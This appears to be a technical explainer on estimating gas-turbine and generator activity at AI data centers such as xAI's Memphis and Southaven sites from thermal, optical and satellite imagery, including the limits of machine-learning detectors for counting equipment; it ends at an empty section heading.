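| Date in 2026 | Survey | First computing hall | Generator yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | SynMax | cooling equipment cold | not mentioned |
| June 3 | SynMax | cooling equipment cold | not mentioned |
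| June 25 | SynMax | parts of the cooling equipment warm | about 25 of 62 running |
| August | Floodlight | not mentioned | at least 45 of 62 running |

The first three rows come from SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, *Still Cold* and *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (all 2026), and the last comes from Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*.

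Other evidence conflicts with the two cold readings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) estimates that the hall began operating around early 2026 with 50 MW of IT power. According to Cleanview, Nebius reported finishing its first two deliveries to Microsoft on time, in November and February, and residents recorded a persistent hum in March. Maintenance logs that Floodlight cites suggest that the first generators ran in October.

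Some of this conflict arises because Epoch AI's evidence establishes the load the hall could have run, while SynMax's images are more direct evidence of the load it was running on March 9 and June 3. Epoch AI relied on company disclosures, an outside estimate and an April satellite image showing about 30 chillers, enough to cool 50 MW. SynMax overstates the heat to expect from a 50 MW hall, at 50 to 170 MW. Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other overhead puts the figure at about 70 MW, but even that would be hard to miss from a drone.

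A small load is easier to miss. If a set of coolers warms the air by 10 °C at full load, the same fans carrying a tenth of the heat warm it by only 1 °C. The hall may therefore have held some working chips on both dates. Some generators could also have been running during either flight, because the two cold readings don't measure generator activity and SynMax's first two reports do not mention the yard.

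### Hot machines that are not generating

A stack stays hot for a while after its turbine stops. Suppose a bare steel stack with walls 5 mm thick starts at 490 °C in a light wind, with the air at 15 °C. At first it loses about 20 kW per square meter and cools about one degree a second. It loses heat more slowly as it cools, so it takes about 12 minutes to reach 200 °C and 45 minutes to reach 50 °C. Insulated stacks, silencers and heavy turbine casings stay warm longer, probably for several hours.

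Residual heat from turbines that had been shut down is a poor explanation for the Memphis images. If only 15 turbines had been running, xAI would have had to shut down the other 18 shortly before the airplane arrived. When it is unclear whether a hot turbine is running, a second pass an hour later would help, because the bare stack of a stopped turbine would have cooled by hundreds of degrees by then.

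A turbine can idle at full speed without generating power, as it does for a few minutes during most starts and stops. It still burns perhaps a quarter of the fuel it burns at full load and sends hot gas up the stack. A thermal image taken then would correctly show that the turbine is running, even though it is supplying no power.

**Standby.** Backup engines often have electric heaters that keep their coolant at around 40 °C so that the engines can start within seconds. A stopped engine may therefore look warm on a cold day, but its exhaust pipe will be cold, so the pipe is a better indicator of whether the engine is running. SynMax counted the running generators at Vineland by their hot stacks. A generator with a hot pipe may only be undergoing a test, however. At an Amazon site in Aldie, Virginia, SynMax found backup generators under load before the data center was fully operational.

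Strong sun can heat a dark steel casing to 60 or 70 °C, but a running stack is far hotter, so this should rarely cause a false count of turbines. Sunlight can more easily distort readings of coolers, which may be only 10 or 15 °C warmer than the air. On June 3 at Vineland, the bare concrete of the unfinished second hall looked warmer than the roof of the finished one, although the second hall had no cooling equipment. SynMax attributed this, and the warm tones on the first hall's roof and pipes, to the sun. A flight before dawn would have avoided the problem.

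Shiny metal can look too cold under a clear sky, but it can also look too hot. For example, a polished duct can reflect the heat of a running stack beside it. Drone-training slides from Las Positas College call thermal imagery "a trickster" because of such reflections.

### Why exhaust temperature is a poor measure of output

A stack's brightness alone does not show that a turbine is running "full tilt", although the reporting team in the PBS film infers this from the bright stack in Abilene.

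A single-shaft turbine turns at the same speed whatever power its generator delivers. To reduce output, the control system can cut the fuel while leaving the airflow unchanged, which makes the exhaust cooler. It can also partly close a ring of adjustable vanes at the air intake, which reduces the airflow along with the fuel and keeps the exhaust hot. Turbines with low-emission burners often use the vanes because those burners work properly only within a narrow range of flame temperatures.

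An energy balance shows how much difference this makes. At full power, the Titan 130 burns about 47 MW of fuel to generate 16.5 MW, which leaves 30 MW of waste heat. Turbines are less efficient at part load, so suppose it needs 62% of that fuel to produce half the power:

1. The turbine burns 0.62 × 46.7 = 28.9 MW of fuel and generates 8.3 MW.
2. The waste heat is 28.9 − 8.3 = 20.6 MW, or 69% of its full-power value.
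3. If the air flow stays the same, the exhaust is 0.69 × 475 = 328 degrees above the outdoor temperature of 15 °C, or about 340 °C.
4. If the vanes cut the air flow to 69% as well, the exhaust stays at 490 °C.

| Operating state | Power | Exhaust temperature | Brightness at 10.9 micrometers, compared with ground at 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 16.5 MW | 490 °C | 17 times |
| Half load, vanes partly closed | 8.3 MW | 490 °C | 17 times |
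| Half load, full air flow | 8.3 MW | about 340 °C | 11 times |
| Full speed, no load | none | about 200 °C | 5 times |

The last row assumes a quarter of the full-load fuel. These are estimates, and a real turbine may combine both methods, using the vanes down to some load and then letting the exhaust cool. Analysts who know the turbine model can look for the manufacturer's part-load figures. Without them, an exhaust temperature of 490 °C is consistent with anything from half to full power.

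Exhaust responds differently to load in other machines. In the LM2500 turbines at Abilene, the compressor slows down at part load, so the exhaust gets somewhat cooler and its flow drops. Many gas-fueled piston engines have slightly hotter exhaust at part load, so the brightest pipe in a row may belong to the engine with the lowest load.

The wrong camera setting can hide real differences in stack temperature. Many drone cameras have a sensitive setting that measures only up to about 150 °C. On that setting, an idling stack at 200 °C and a fully loaded one at 490 °C would both appear in the brightest color. A less sensitive setting for hot objects avoids this. The pilot also has to save the temperature data, not just a color picture.

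A count of hot stacks is also a poor measure of total output, because sites that run without the grid often keep more turbines on than they need, each below full load, so that the rest can take over if one fails. If all the turbines in Memphis were the same size, 33 of them at 45% load would have produced about as much power as 15 at full load. The thermal images contradict the mayor's statement that the others were off, but they don't show how much power xAI was generating.

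SynMax similarly treats all 25 hot generators at Vineland as fully loaded when it estimates their output at 35 to 50 MW. That is 1.4 to 2 MW each, but SynMax gives the typical rating of such units as 1 to 1.5 MW, so the 25 would produce at most 25 to 38 MW.

Coolers may indicate load better than stacks do, because operators can switch off whole sections. The mix of warm and cold sections on the Vineland roof fits SynMax's reading that the hall was partly loaded. But the share of warm sections is only a rough guide, since an operator can also spread a small load over every cooler and slow the fans.

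### What repeated images add

A turbine that runs a quarter of the time has a one-in-four chance of running at the moment of any single image. Repeated images narrow down how often it runs. Suppose a stack is hot in 8 of 10 independent images, and let p be the true share of the time that the turbine is hot. A 95% interval, of the type that statisticians call a Wilson interval, contains every value of p that satisfies:

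|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 10)

The square root is the typical random error in a share based on ten images. The solutions range from 0.49 to 0.94, so the turbine was on about 49% to 94% of the time. That is enough to reject a claim that it runs only for monthly tests, but it could still be running anywhere from half the time to nearly all the time.

| Images | Hot in | 95% interval for the share of time running |
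|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Quadrupling the number of images roughly halves the width of the interval. At SynMax's price, 40 drone visits would cost $40,000, although each visit covers every turbine at the site.

The formula works only if the images are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. Ten images from one afternoon mostly record the same run. Images from successive days can also record the same run, because an operator may leave a turbine on for weeks. If each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, ten images provide about as much information as three independent ones.

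Satellites that pass at fixed hours can also give a biased estimate of how often a plant runs, and taking more images does not correct it. Suppose a plant runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. every day, which is 33% of the time. Ten satellite images taken shortly after midnight would all show it hot, and the formula would give an interval of 72% to 100%. Drones can fly at varied hours, so an analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the flight times at random.

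Bad weather still leaves gaps in the imagery because ice, wind and rain keep drones from flying. Simon had planned to reach Southaven earlier in January, but a winter storm stopped him from traveling or flying a drone for nearly a week. Severe cold also strains the grid, so backup turbines may run most on days when drones can't fly.

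## How are turbines, engines and backup generators told apart in optical images?

In optical images with pixels of about 50 cm or smaller, an analyst can usually tell a turbine from a piston engine or a backup diesel generator by the parts on top of it and by where it stands. The most detailed public guide is *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which a trained imagery analyst developed mainly from large American data centers. It presents its visual patterns as guidelines, not strict rules, and the turbines in Southaven don't fit one of them.

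### Turbines

A turbine needs much more air than a piston engine of the same power, so it has a much larger intake. The Titan 130 draws in about 45 cubic meters of air a second. If the air passes through the filters at 3 meters a second, the filter area must be about 15 square meters. From above, the filter housing looks like a square gray box near the exhaust stack. According to FAS, turbines are also larger than backup generators and usually stand in rows, all facing the same way.

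The Titan 130 generator set measures 14.0 by 3.2 m, according to Solar Turbines. The mobile version, the SMT-130, is somewhat longer because of its trailer. APR Energy's *TM2500 GEN8 Mobile Gas Turbine* (2025) lists the TM2500's footprint as 24 by 6.5 m. It comes on three trailers and has its air filter and exhaust on top, so one without those parts is not ready to run.

FAS describes turbine stacks as circular from above. This is true of the SMT-130, but the TM2500 has a rectangular stack, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). Aerial photographs show 18 turbines in Southaven on October 31, 2025. xAI's consultant had told the state regulator that ten of them would be TM2500s, so an analyst looking only for circular stacks would have missed more than half of the turbines.

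### Engines and backup diesels

Large gas engines often stand indoors, in a long hall with a row of exhaust pipes and banks of radiators on the roof or beside the wall. If each engine has its own pipe, counting the pipes gives the number of engines. The pipes may be only half a meter wide, so their shadows can be easier to find than the pipes. A radiator bank is much larger, typically about 10 by 2.4 m, with two rows of fans.

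Smaller gas engines and most backup diesels come in containers. Caterpillar's *C13, C15, C18 WP Enclosure. 350-600 kW 60 Hz* lists diesel enclosures 4.9 to 7.3 m long and about 2 m wide. Large data centers mostly use 2 to 3 MW generators, in enclosures at least as big as a 40-foot shipping container (12.2 by 2.4 m). The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* describes plans for an 80 MW site with 33 backup diesels. Backups usually stand in regular rows along the walls of the data hall.

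FAS separates backup generators from cooling units by their lack of fans. A diesel generator does have a fan, but it normally stands upright behind a radiator at one end of the enclosure, where a satellite can't see it. Some enclosures instead send the air up through a grille, which could look like a fan from above.

### Cooling equipment

Fans are the clearest sign of cooling equipment. A cooling tower has a few large ones, and an air-cooled chiller has many small ones in a grid. Epoch AI notes that the fans sometimes look like dark holes.

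Air-cooled condensers, a dry type of cooler, have large fans and can be mistaken for cooling towers. Epoch AI made this mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, and its model then estimated the building's capacity at 1.5 GW. That figure was unrealistic for the building's size, which exposed the mistake, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

### Pixels needed

The table gives each object's size in pixels, as length by width or as a diameter. The stack, pipe, radiator and chiller-fan sizes are typical values.

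| Object | Size | 10 m pixels | 3 m pixels | 50 cm pixels | 30 cm pixels | Coarsest usable pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan 130 turbine set | 14.0 × 3.2 m | 1.4 × 0.3 | 4.7 × 1.1 | 28 × 6 | 47 × 11 | 50 cm |
| TM2500 turbine | 24 × 6.5 m | 2.4 × 0.7 | 8 × 2 | 48 × 13 | 80 × 22 | 50 cm |
| Turbine stack | 2 m | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 50 cm |
| Engine-hall radiator bank | 10 × 2.4 m | 1 × 0.2 | 3.3 × 0.8 | 20 × 5 | 33 × 8 | 50 cm |
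| Engine exhaust pipe | 0.5 m | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 30 cm, with a shadow |
| Large diesel or gas engine in a container | 12.2 × 2.4 m | 1.2 × 0.2 | 4.1 × 0.8 | 24 × 5 | 41 × 8 | 50 cm |
| Cooling-tower fan | 5.5 m | 0.6 | 1.8 | 11 | 18 | 50 cm |
| Chiller fan | 0.9 m | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3 | under 30 cm |

FAS sets 50 cm as the largest pixel size for the main features of a data center, including generators and cooling towers. It says that chiller fans generally need pixels smaller than 30 cm, while Epoch AI accepts 30 cm. The pixel-size limits for radiators and engine pipes are estimates.

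The limit is stricter for chiller fans because they stand close together. To separate the items in a repeating pattern, an image needs more than two pixels per repeat. If the fans' centers are 1.1 m apart, 50 cm pixels provide 2.2 pixels per fan, which leaves almost no margin for blur, while 30 cm pixels provide 3.7.

Coarser images can still show that something has arrived. At 3 m resolution, a row of turbines looks like a striped block, but so does a row of parked trucks. At 10 m, the row of turbines is a pale patch a few pixels across.

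Color is also less sharp than the pixel size suggests, because many satellites with 30 cm images record that detail only in black and white and record color in pixels about 1.2 m wide. The color of a cable or small vent is therefore less reliable than its outline.

### The Colossus image of October 19, 2025

FAS used these cues to identify 12 gas turbines in an Airbus satellite image of Colossus 1 in Memphis. It started with the round exhaust stacks. Just north of them were square gray air filters, and north of those were white-blue shapes like mushroom caps, which cast curved shadows. The units stood together in neat rows and faced the same way.

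The sequence of parts is stronger evidence than any one part. A circle could be a tank, and a gray square could be a transformer, but few other machines would repeat the same parts in the same order along a row. FAS does not identify the mushroom caps. They may be part of the ventilation system, since Solar Turbines' *Solar Mobile Turbomachinery* lists ventilation fans and a separate generator air filter among the parts of a smaller trailer-mounted turbine.

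The analyst knew that the site had turbines, could compare the image with an aerial photograph from March, and had helped annotate the site for Epoch AI, so this was not a blind test. But Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* later reached the same count, finding 12 turbines in an image from May 13, 2026, and identified them as SMT-130s.

FAS's identification of the backup generators is less convincing. It describes them as pale containers with no strong visual indicators, and says that long white boxes suggest backup generators. Large batteries look much the same from above. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks at the site, each a white box nearly 9 m long, and listed no diesels, so some or all of the "backup generators" could be batteries.

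FAS also concludes that xAI was complying with its permit. The county had approved 15 turbines in July, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), so 12 is within the limit. The image supports that conclusion only for the number of turbines on that date. It can't show whether they met their emission limits.

### Machines that look alike

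**Gas engines and diesels.** A 2 MW gas engine and a 2 MW diesel can come in nearly identical containers, though the gas engine may run all year and the diesel only a few hours a month. Location is often the best clue. Backup generators stand against the hall, while the gas generators in Vineland have their own yard, well away from the halls. A gas pipeline with a pressure-reducing station also suggests engines meant for regular use, as do large radiators on the container roofs. Diesel tanks are less useful because they are often underneath the engine.

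In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported seven 35 MW turbines operating in Southaven. Emails that the NAACP obtained from the state regulator describe seven 16.5 MW SMT-130s and a plan to add ten TM2500s. xAI's consultant had the equipment list, so the emails are probably right about the model. If so, SemiAnalysis reported the correct number of turbines but more than twice their true capacity.

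**Stored and connected machines.** When the mayor of Memphis said in April 2025 that xAI's extra turbines were in storage, the evidence against his claim came from a thermal flight. An optical image can only hint at whether a turbine is stored or connected. Stored trailers often stand close together, with no room for maintenance and no cables or pipes leading to them. But the signs of connection can be very small. Solar Turbines says that its 5 MW trailer, the SMT60, has only three main connections and takes less than six hours to set up, so a unit that looks parked in a morning image could be running by evening.

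**Roofs and walls.** A roof hides an engine completely, so only the pipes and radiators can be counted. A sound wall hides less. xAI says it is investing in sound walls and silencers for Southaven. A wall 10 m high, seen from 30 degrees off the vertical, would hide a strip of ground about 6 m wide behind it, enough to cover a Titan 130 parked alongside. An image taken from nearly overhead would show most of that strip, though the wall's shadow may still darken the machines.

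Some equipment in an image may not belong to the data center. The Southaven site is near the Tennessee Valley Authority's 200 MW gas plant, so a carelessly drawn site boundary could add that plant's generators to the count.

### Shadows, cables and transformers

A shadow gives an object's height:

Height = shadow length × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

Shadow length distinguishes the LM2500XPRESS turbine unit from the small Caterpillar enclosures more clearly than width does. In Memphis on a mid-October morning, the sun is about 40 degrees above the horizon when many imaging satellites pass. At that angle, the turbine unit, which GE Vernova lists as 8.2 m tall, would cast a shadow 9.8 m long, or about 33 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. The tallest of the small Caterpillar enclosures, at 3.2 m, would cast a shadow of 3.8 m, about 20 pixels shorter. The turbine unit is only about a meter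 wider than that enclosure, or three pixels. In a tight row, each machine's shadow may fall on the next one, so the best place to measure is at the end of the row.

Height also makes thin exhaust pipes easier to see. At 30 cm resolution, a pipe half a meter wide is less than two pixels across, but if it rises 8 m above the ground, its shadow is more than 30 pixels long.

Transformers and cables show where a generator's power goes. Generators that supply a whole site usually feed large transformers or a substation, while backups connect to electrical equipment close to the hall. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* uses red cables to judge whether the site's substations are connected. The third substation looked complete in September 2025 but apparently was not yet connected. By February 2026, red cables ran from it to the building. A lack of visible cables is weaker evidence, because operators can bury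 them.

### A series of dated images

Images of the same site taken on different dates can show roughly when turbines were connected. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Southaven turbines are in place but not fully connected on September 8, 2025. On October 19 they look connected, with little construction around them. SemiAnalysis already described them as operating in September, so a few may have been running while work continued on the rest.

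Dates also explain some of the conflicting turbine counts for Southaven:

| Date | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | aerial photographs |
| February 9, 2026 | at least 27 | satellite image |
| April 2026 | 33 | belief of the groups suing xAI |
| after the April lawsuit | 46 | state regulator |
| mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |

Cleanview says xAI installed 19 more temporary turbines between March and May, which accounts for the rise from 27 to 46. The remaining 13 might be later arrivals, machines the regulator had not counted, or other trailers that look like turbines. An image from the date of the regulator's count would help distinguish between these explanations.

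Earlier images can also show what a roof now covers. FAS suggests using construction images to estimate the number of server rows in a data hall, and the same approach should work for engines, which need heavy foundations visible before the roof goes on. Foundations may also help distinguish xAI's permanent turbines from its temporary ones. Of the 41 turbines in its Southaven permit, 17 are Titan 130s, the same model as in the SMT-130 trailers, so a concrete base may be the main difference visible from above.

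### What an optical image cannot show

A generator looks the same in an optical image whether it is on or off. In Southaven on October 31, 2025, ordinary photographs showed 18 turbines, while thermal images from the same day showed at least nine running. The cooling units SynMax found cold in Vineland in March 2026 were fully installed, so an optical image alone would have suggested that the hall was ready or already operating.

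Optical images can sometimes show that fans are spinning. Many satellite cameras record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a different place in each color and leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. But a few moving fans are weak evidence, because operators test fans before they install chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes fringes on a few fans at a building that it counts as having no working computers. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* uses steam as evidence that two buildings were running. Fan motion and steam both come from cooling equipment, so they don't show whether the generators are running, and the halls could be drawing their power from the grid.

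The shape of a machine does not show which fuel it burns either. APR Energy says the TM2500 can switch between natural gas, liquefied petroleum gas and diesel without stopping to change equipment. A pipeline or a row of tanks shows which fuels a site could use, but a site with both could be burning either fuel.

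## How does a machine-learning detector count generators?

A machine-learning detector draws a box around each machine it finds in an image, and the number of boxes is the count. No published detector appears to report its accuracy on gas turbines or generator sets, although researchers have often applied machine learning to images of energy systems, such as solar panels and power lines. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data*, found 185 papers on this up to March 2020. The closest published detectors are for cooling equipment, and the better ones find around nine in ten units in sharp aerial images. A generator detector might do as well on average, but tightly packed rows of generators make a large error at any one site more likely than that average suggests.

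### From labeled images to a count

People first draw boxes around the machines in a set of training images and label each box by type. The software adjusts its internal settings until its own boxes match theirs. For generators, the training images would need labeled examples of turbines, gas engines and diesels, which look different from one another, and plenty of trucks, batteries and transformers without boxes.

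A satellite scene is too large to process all at once, so the software cuts it into overlapping tiles. The overlap should be wider than the longest machine, so that every machine appears whole in at least one tile. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) cuts aerial images into tiles 800 pixels wide that overlap by 200 pixels, or 60 m at 30 cm per pixel. TowerScout, a cooling-tower detector, overlaps its 1,280-pixel tiles by 5%, or 64 pixels. At 30 cm per pixel that is 19 m, so two neighboring tiles could each contain only part of a 24 m TM2500 turbine.

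Most detectors draw boxes with sides parallel to the edges of the image, which works badly for long machines in a diagonal row. For example, a container 12 m long and 2.4 m wide, at 45 degrees to the image edges, fills only 28% of the smallest upright box around it, a square 10.2 m wide. If the containers' centers are 4 m apart, each box covers much of the next container. A detector with rotated boxes turns each box to match its machine, so the boxes in a row don't overlap.

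The software next removes duplicates, because a detector often draws several boxes around one machine, and a machine in the overlap between tiles may get boxes from both. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. It can't distinguish two boxes on one machine from two boxes on neighboring machines. With upright boxes and a low overlap limit, it could delete the box around every second container in a diagonal row.

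Each remaining box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software counts the boxes above a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold can change the count a great deal. *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires' disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes TowerScout, whose first stage gave 790 objects in images of New York and Philadelphia a score between 0.25 and 0.65. Of these, 563 were cooling towers and 227 were not. A threshold of 0.65 would have discarded all 563 towers, while a threshold of 0.25 would have kept all 227 false ones. TowerScout instead passes the uncertain objects to a second model, which classifies a close-up of each as a tower or not.

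### Intersection over union and average precision

To score a detector, researchers need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is **intersection over union** (IoU), the area that the detector's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area that the two cover together. Suppose the detector's box is the right size for a 12 by 2.4 m container but lies 0.8 m too far to one side:

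1. The boxes share 12 × 1.6 = 19.2 square meters.
2. Together they cover 12 × 3.2 = 38.4 square meters.
3. The IoU is 19.2 ÷ 38.4 = 0.5.

An error of 0.8 m across the container's width is less than three pixels in a 30 cm image, but it lowers the IoU to 0.5, a common minimum for a correct box. The same error along the container's length would leave the IoU at 0.88. Boxes around long, narrow machines therefore need to be very accurate, at least across the width.

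The detector uses the same overlap measure to remove duplicates. The upright boxes around neighboring containers in the diagonal row have an IoU of 0.35. An IoU limit of 0.3 would delete boxes around real machines, while a limit of 0.5 would keep them but leave more duplicates.

**Average precision** combines precision and recall across all possible confidence thresholds. Suppose a site has four generators and a detector draws five boxes:

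| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | no | 60% | 75% |

Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and the average precision is the sum of those steps, each multiplied by the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The generator the detector missed adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all object types. If the detector scored 0.69 for turbines and 0.91 for engines, its mAP would be 0.80.

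A detector's mAP is not a reliable guide to how accurately it counts. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector would count four generators, which is correct only because one false box offsets one missed generator. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Dabaja and Celik average over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which is strict, while Wong and colleagues count any overlap as a hit.

### Detectors for cooling equipment

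The published detector closest to this task finds air-cooled chillers, rooftop air conditioners and cooling towers. Barth, Menberg and colleagues trained it for *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (2025), using images from ten German and American cities with pixels of 7 to 30 cm. The dataset has 112,800 image tiles and more than 300,000 labels, though many of the labels mark the same unit in rotated or overlapping views. The detector traces the outline of each unit, which avoids the problem with upright boxes, and its mAP is 0.83. A second model counts the fans on each chiller, and its total was within 1% of the true number.

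Generators, like chillers, are small rectangular units that often stand in rows, so much of this should apply to them too. But most generators lack the visible fans that chillers have. The detector scored lowest, 0.80, on cooling towers whose fans are hidden at the bottom or side, which suggests that generators would also be somewhat harder to detect.

Even 0.83 is probably too high. Barth and colleagues cut overlapping tiles from the same images, made six rotated versions of each unit, and set aside 10% of the tiles for testing. Unless they put all views of a unit in the same set, which the paper does not mention, many test tiles would show units the detector had trained on.

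TowerScout has a better test because it includes two cities that were not in its training data. Public health investigators use it to find cooling towers, which can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Wong and colleagues trained it on 2,051 images with 7,292 labeled towers, mostly from Google Maps. They give the area of each tile as about 21 square kilometers, which would make the pixels 3.6 m wide. They probably meant 0.021 square kilometers, which would make the pixels about 11 cm wide.

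| Test area | Real towers | Boxes | Recall | Precision | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Philadelphia | 1,663 | 1,756 | 95.1% | 90.1% | +6% |
| Boston (new to the detector) | 631 | 715 | 91.6% | 80.8% | +13% |
| Athens, Georgia (new to the detector) | 61 | 62 | 86.9% | 85.5% | +2% |

The last column is the number of boxes divided by the number of real towers. Athens has the lowest recall, but its count is the most accurate because the eight towers TowerScout missed nearly cancel its nine false boxes. Boston's count is too high because the false boxes far outnumber the missed towers. Many of TowerScout's false boxes were on other air conditioners or round objects such as water tanks and patio umbrellas.

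The any-overlap rule suits TowerScout's purpose because investigators only need a tower's address. It is too lenient for counting generators in a row, where a badly placed box could touch two machines and still count as correct.

People disagree about the count too. Four epidemiologists searched the same 45 blocks of New York and found 269, 297, 302 and 375 cooling towers. TowerScout found 351 in 7.6 seconds, while the epidemiologists took an average of 84 minutes. Wong and colleagues don't give a true total for those blocks, so the comparison shows that the detector was faster but not whether it was more accurate.

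### Wind turbines, solar farms and whole facilities

Coarser images can be enough when the objects stand far apart. *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2025) mapped 375,197 wind turbines worldwide in images with 4.7 m pixels, with 90.8% precision and 81.6% recall on its test set. Wind turbines are usually hundreds of meters apart, and their long shadows make them easier to detect. Generators are often less than one pixel apart in images that coarse.

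The team's results for solar farms are a better guide to what may go wrong with rows of generators. The solar model found 80% of the panel area when measured pixel by pixel, but it correctly found only 20% of the installations when measured by object. A model can label nearly all the right pixels and still split one object into several or merge several into one. With a row of generators, those errors would make the count inaccurate even if the area estimate was good.

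The remaining tests classify whole facilities without counting anything in them. Zhu, Lui and colleagues trained a model in *METER-ML* (2022) to recognize six kinds of site that emit methane, using 86,599 locations in the United States. The model scored 0.82 on a version of average precision for oil refineries and terminals, which have large round tanks, but only 0.35 for natural gas processing plants, which look more like a turbine yard. Changing the pixel size from 1 m to 3 m lowered the overall score on the validation images only from 0.55 to 0.53. Sharp images may therefore matter less for recognizing a facility than for counting what is in it.

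Free Sentinel-2 images can also show what kind of cooling a power plant has. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (Mommert, Scheibenreif and colleagues, 2021) reports 87.5% mean accuracy on four cooling types with 10 m pixels. Accuracy was 99% for plants that take cooling water from a river or the sea, because the water is easy to see, but 70% for towers with fans, the type most like data center equipment. The dataset had about ten images of each plant, and the team split it at random by image, so the model had probably trained on other images of most of the plants in its test. The dataset also had only 22 fan-cooled plants, all in Europe, so the 70% is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be at new sites.

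### Models without special training

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so an analyst can ask one how many turbines are in a picture without training it on labeled images of generators. The answers get less accurate as the number of objects grows. *GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on aerial images of cars, trucks, ships and storage tanks. Most began to undercount seriously above about five objects. Qwen3-VL-8B counted 10 vehicles in an image that contained 33.

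For this model, the team fitted a curve to images with more than five objects:

Answer = 1.36 × (true number)^0.76

If the curve also held for generators, the model would count about 18 in a group of 30. Splitting the image into three parts with ten generators each would raise the total to 23, and six parts with five each would raise it to 28. But a model may count generators where there are none. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the average count for an empty part was between 0.8 and 2.4 objects, depending on the model. They therefore split an image mainly when the model's count is above five. For the image with 33 vehicles, this raised the total from 10 to 30.

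Larger commercial models count better but still make mistakes. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the objects exactly in about half of a set of ordinary photographs, which had 8 to 80 objects each, and was off by about three on average. Those were not aerial images, and newer models may do better. The commercial models in *GeoSolver* (2026) had much more difficulty placing boxes in aerial images, typically with a mean IoU below 0.15. Without boxes, an analyst can't check which machines the model counted.

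A more promising approach is to show a model one example. SAM 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, outlines every object in an image that matches a word or a sample box. Dabaja and Celik tested it on 20 types of object in aerial and satellite images. Its mAP was 11.7 out of 100 with words alone, but 67.4 with a box around one real example in the same image. The second score is somewhat inflated because it includes the example itself and because the researchers prompted the model only for objects that were present. Still, an analyst who can recognize one turbine could draw a box around it and use the model to search for the rest of the row.

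### Why one row can spoil the count

Suppose a site has 30 generators, and a detector has 90% recall and 95% precision:

1. The detector finds 0.90 × 30 = 27 of the generators.
2. These are 95% of its boxes, so it draws 27 ÷ 0.95 = 28.4 boxes.
3. About 1.4 of the boxes are false, and the expected count is about 28.

That is the average over many such sites. The spread around it depends on whether the detector's errors are independent. Generators in a row are usually the same model, face the same way and have the same shadows, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss its neighbors. If the rows have m generators each and the correlation between any two in a row is ρ, the standard deviation of the number found is:

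√(30 × 0.9 × 0.1 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ])

The table applies this to three rows of ten and adds a small allowance for false boxes, which it treats as independent.

| Correlation within a row | Expected count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 28 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 (finds or misses whole rows) | 28 | 5 |

In the last case, the detector finds all three rows 73% of the time and draws about 31 boxes. Most of the rest of the time, it misses one row and draws about 21. The average count is 28, but the detector almost never draws that many boxes in a single run.

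False detections can also come in rows. A detector that mistook the 119 white battery units at Colossus 1 for generators would count 131 generators there instead of 12. To show how well a detector counts, developers should therefore publish the error in the total count at each test site, as well as precision and recall over all the machines.

### New places, seasons and cameras

Performance often drops when the images differ from the training data. The state of Utah ran a trained version of TowerScout on its own aerial images, and staff checked every detection with a confidence above 0.5. They confirmed 1,561 tower locations from 6,324 detections, or about one in four (Neemann, 2023, *Results Update*). The comparison with Boston's 81% precision is inexact because Utah searched whole towns, where most buildings have no cooling tower, and some of the detections may have been duplicates.

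A machine looks different from season to season, mainly because its shadow changes length. At midday in Memphis, a turbine unit 8.2 m tall casts a shadow about 13 m long in late December and less than 2 m long in late June. A detector trained only on summer images might mistake the winter shadows for gaps or extra machines. Wong and colleagues found that slanted shadows from tall buildings affected TowerScout. Snow could also hide the pale roofs of containers.

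Switching to a new camera can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as moving to a new city. *Estimating installed cooling capacities on city scale* (Barth, Schüppler and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version of the Karlsruhe chiller detector found 93% of units at 8 cm per pixel, but that its performance depended strongly on pixel size. The best satellite images have pixels almost four times as wide. A developer can prepare by blurring aerial training images to match the satellite's resolution, but should still test the detector on real satellite images.

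### The shortage of labeled sites

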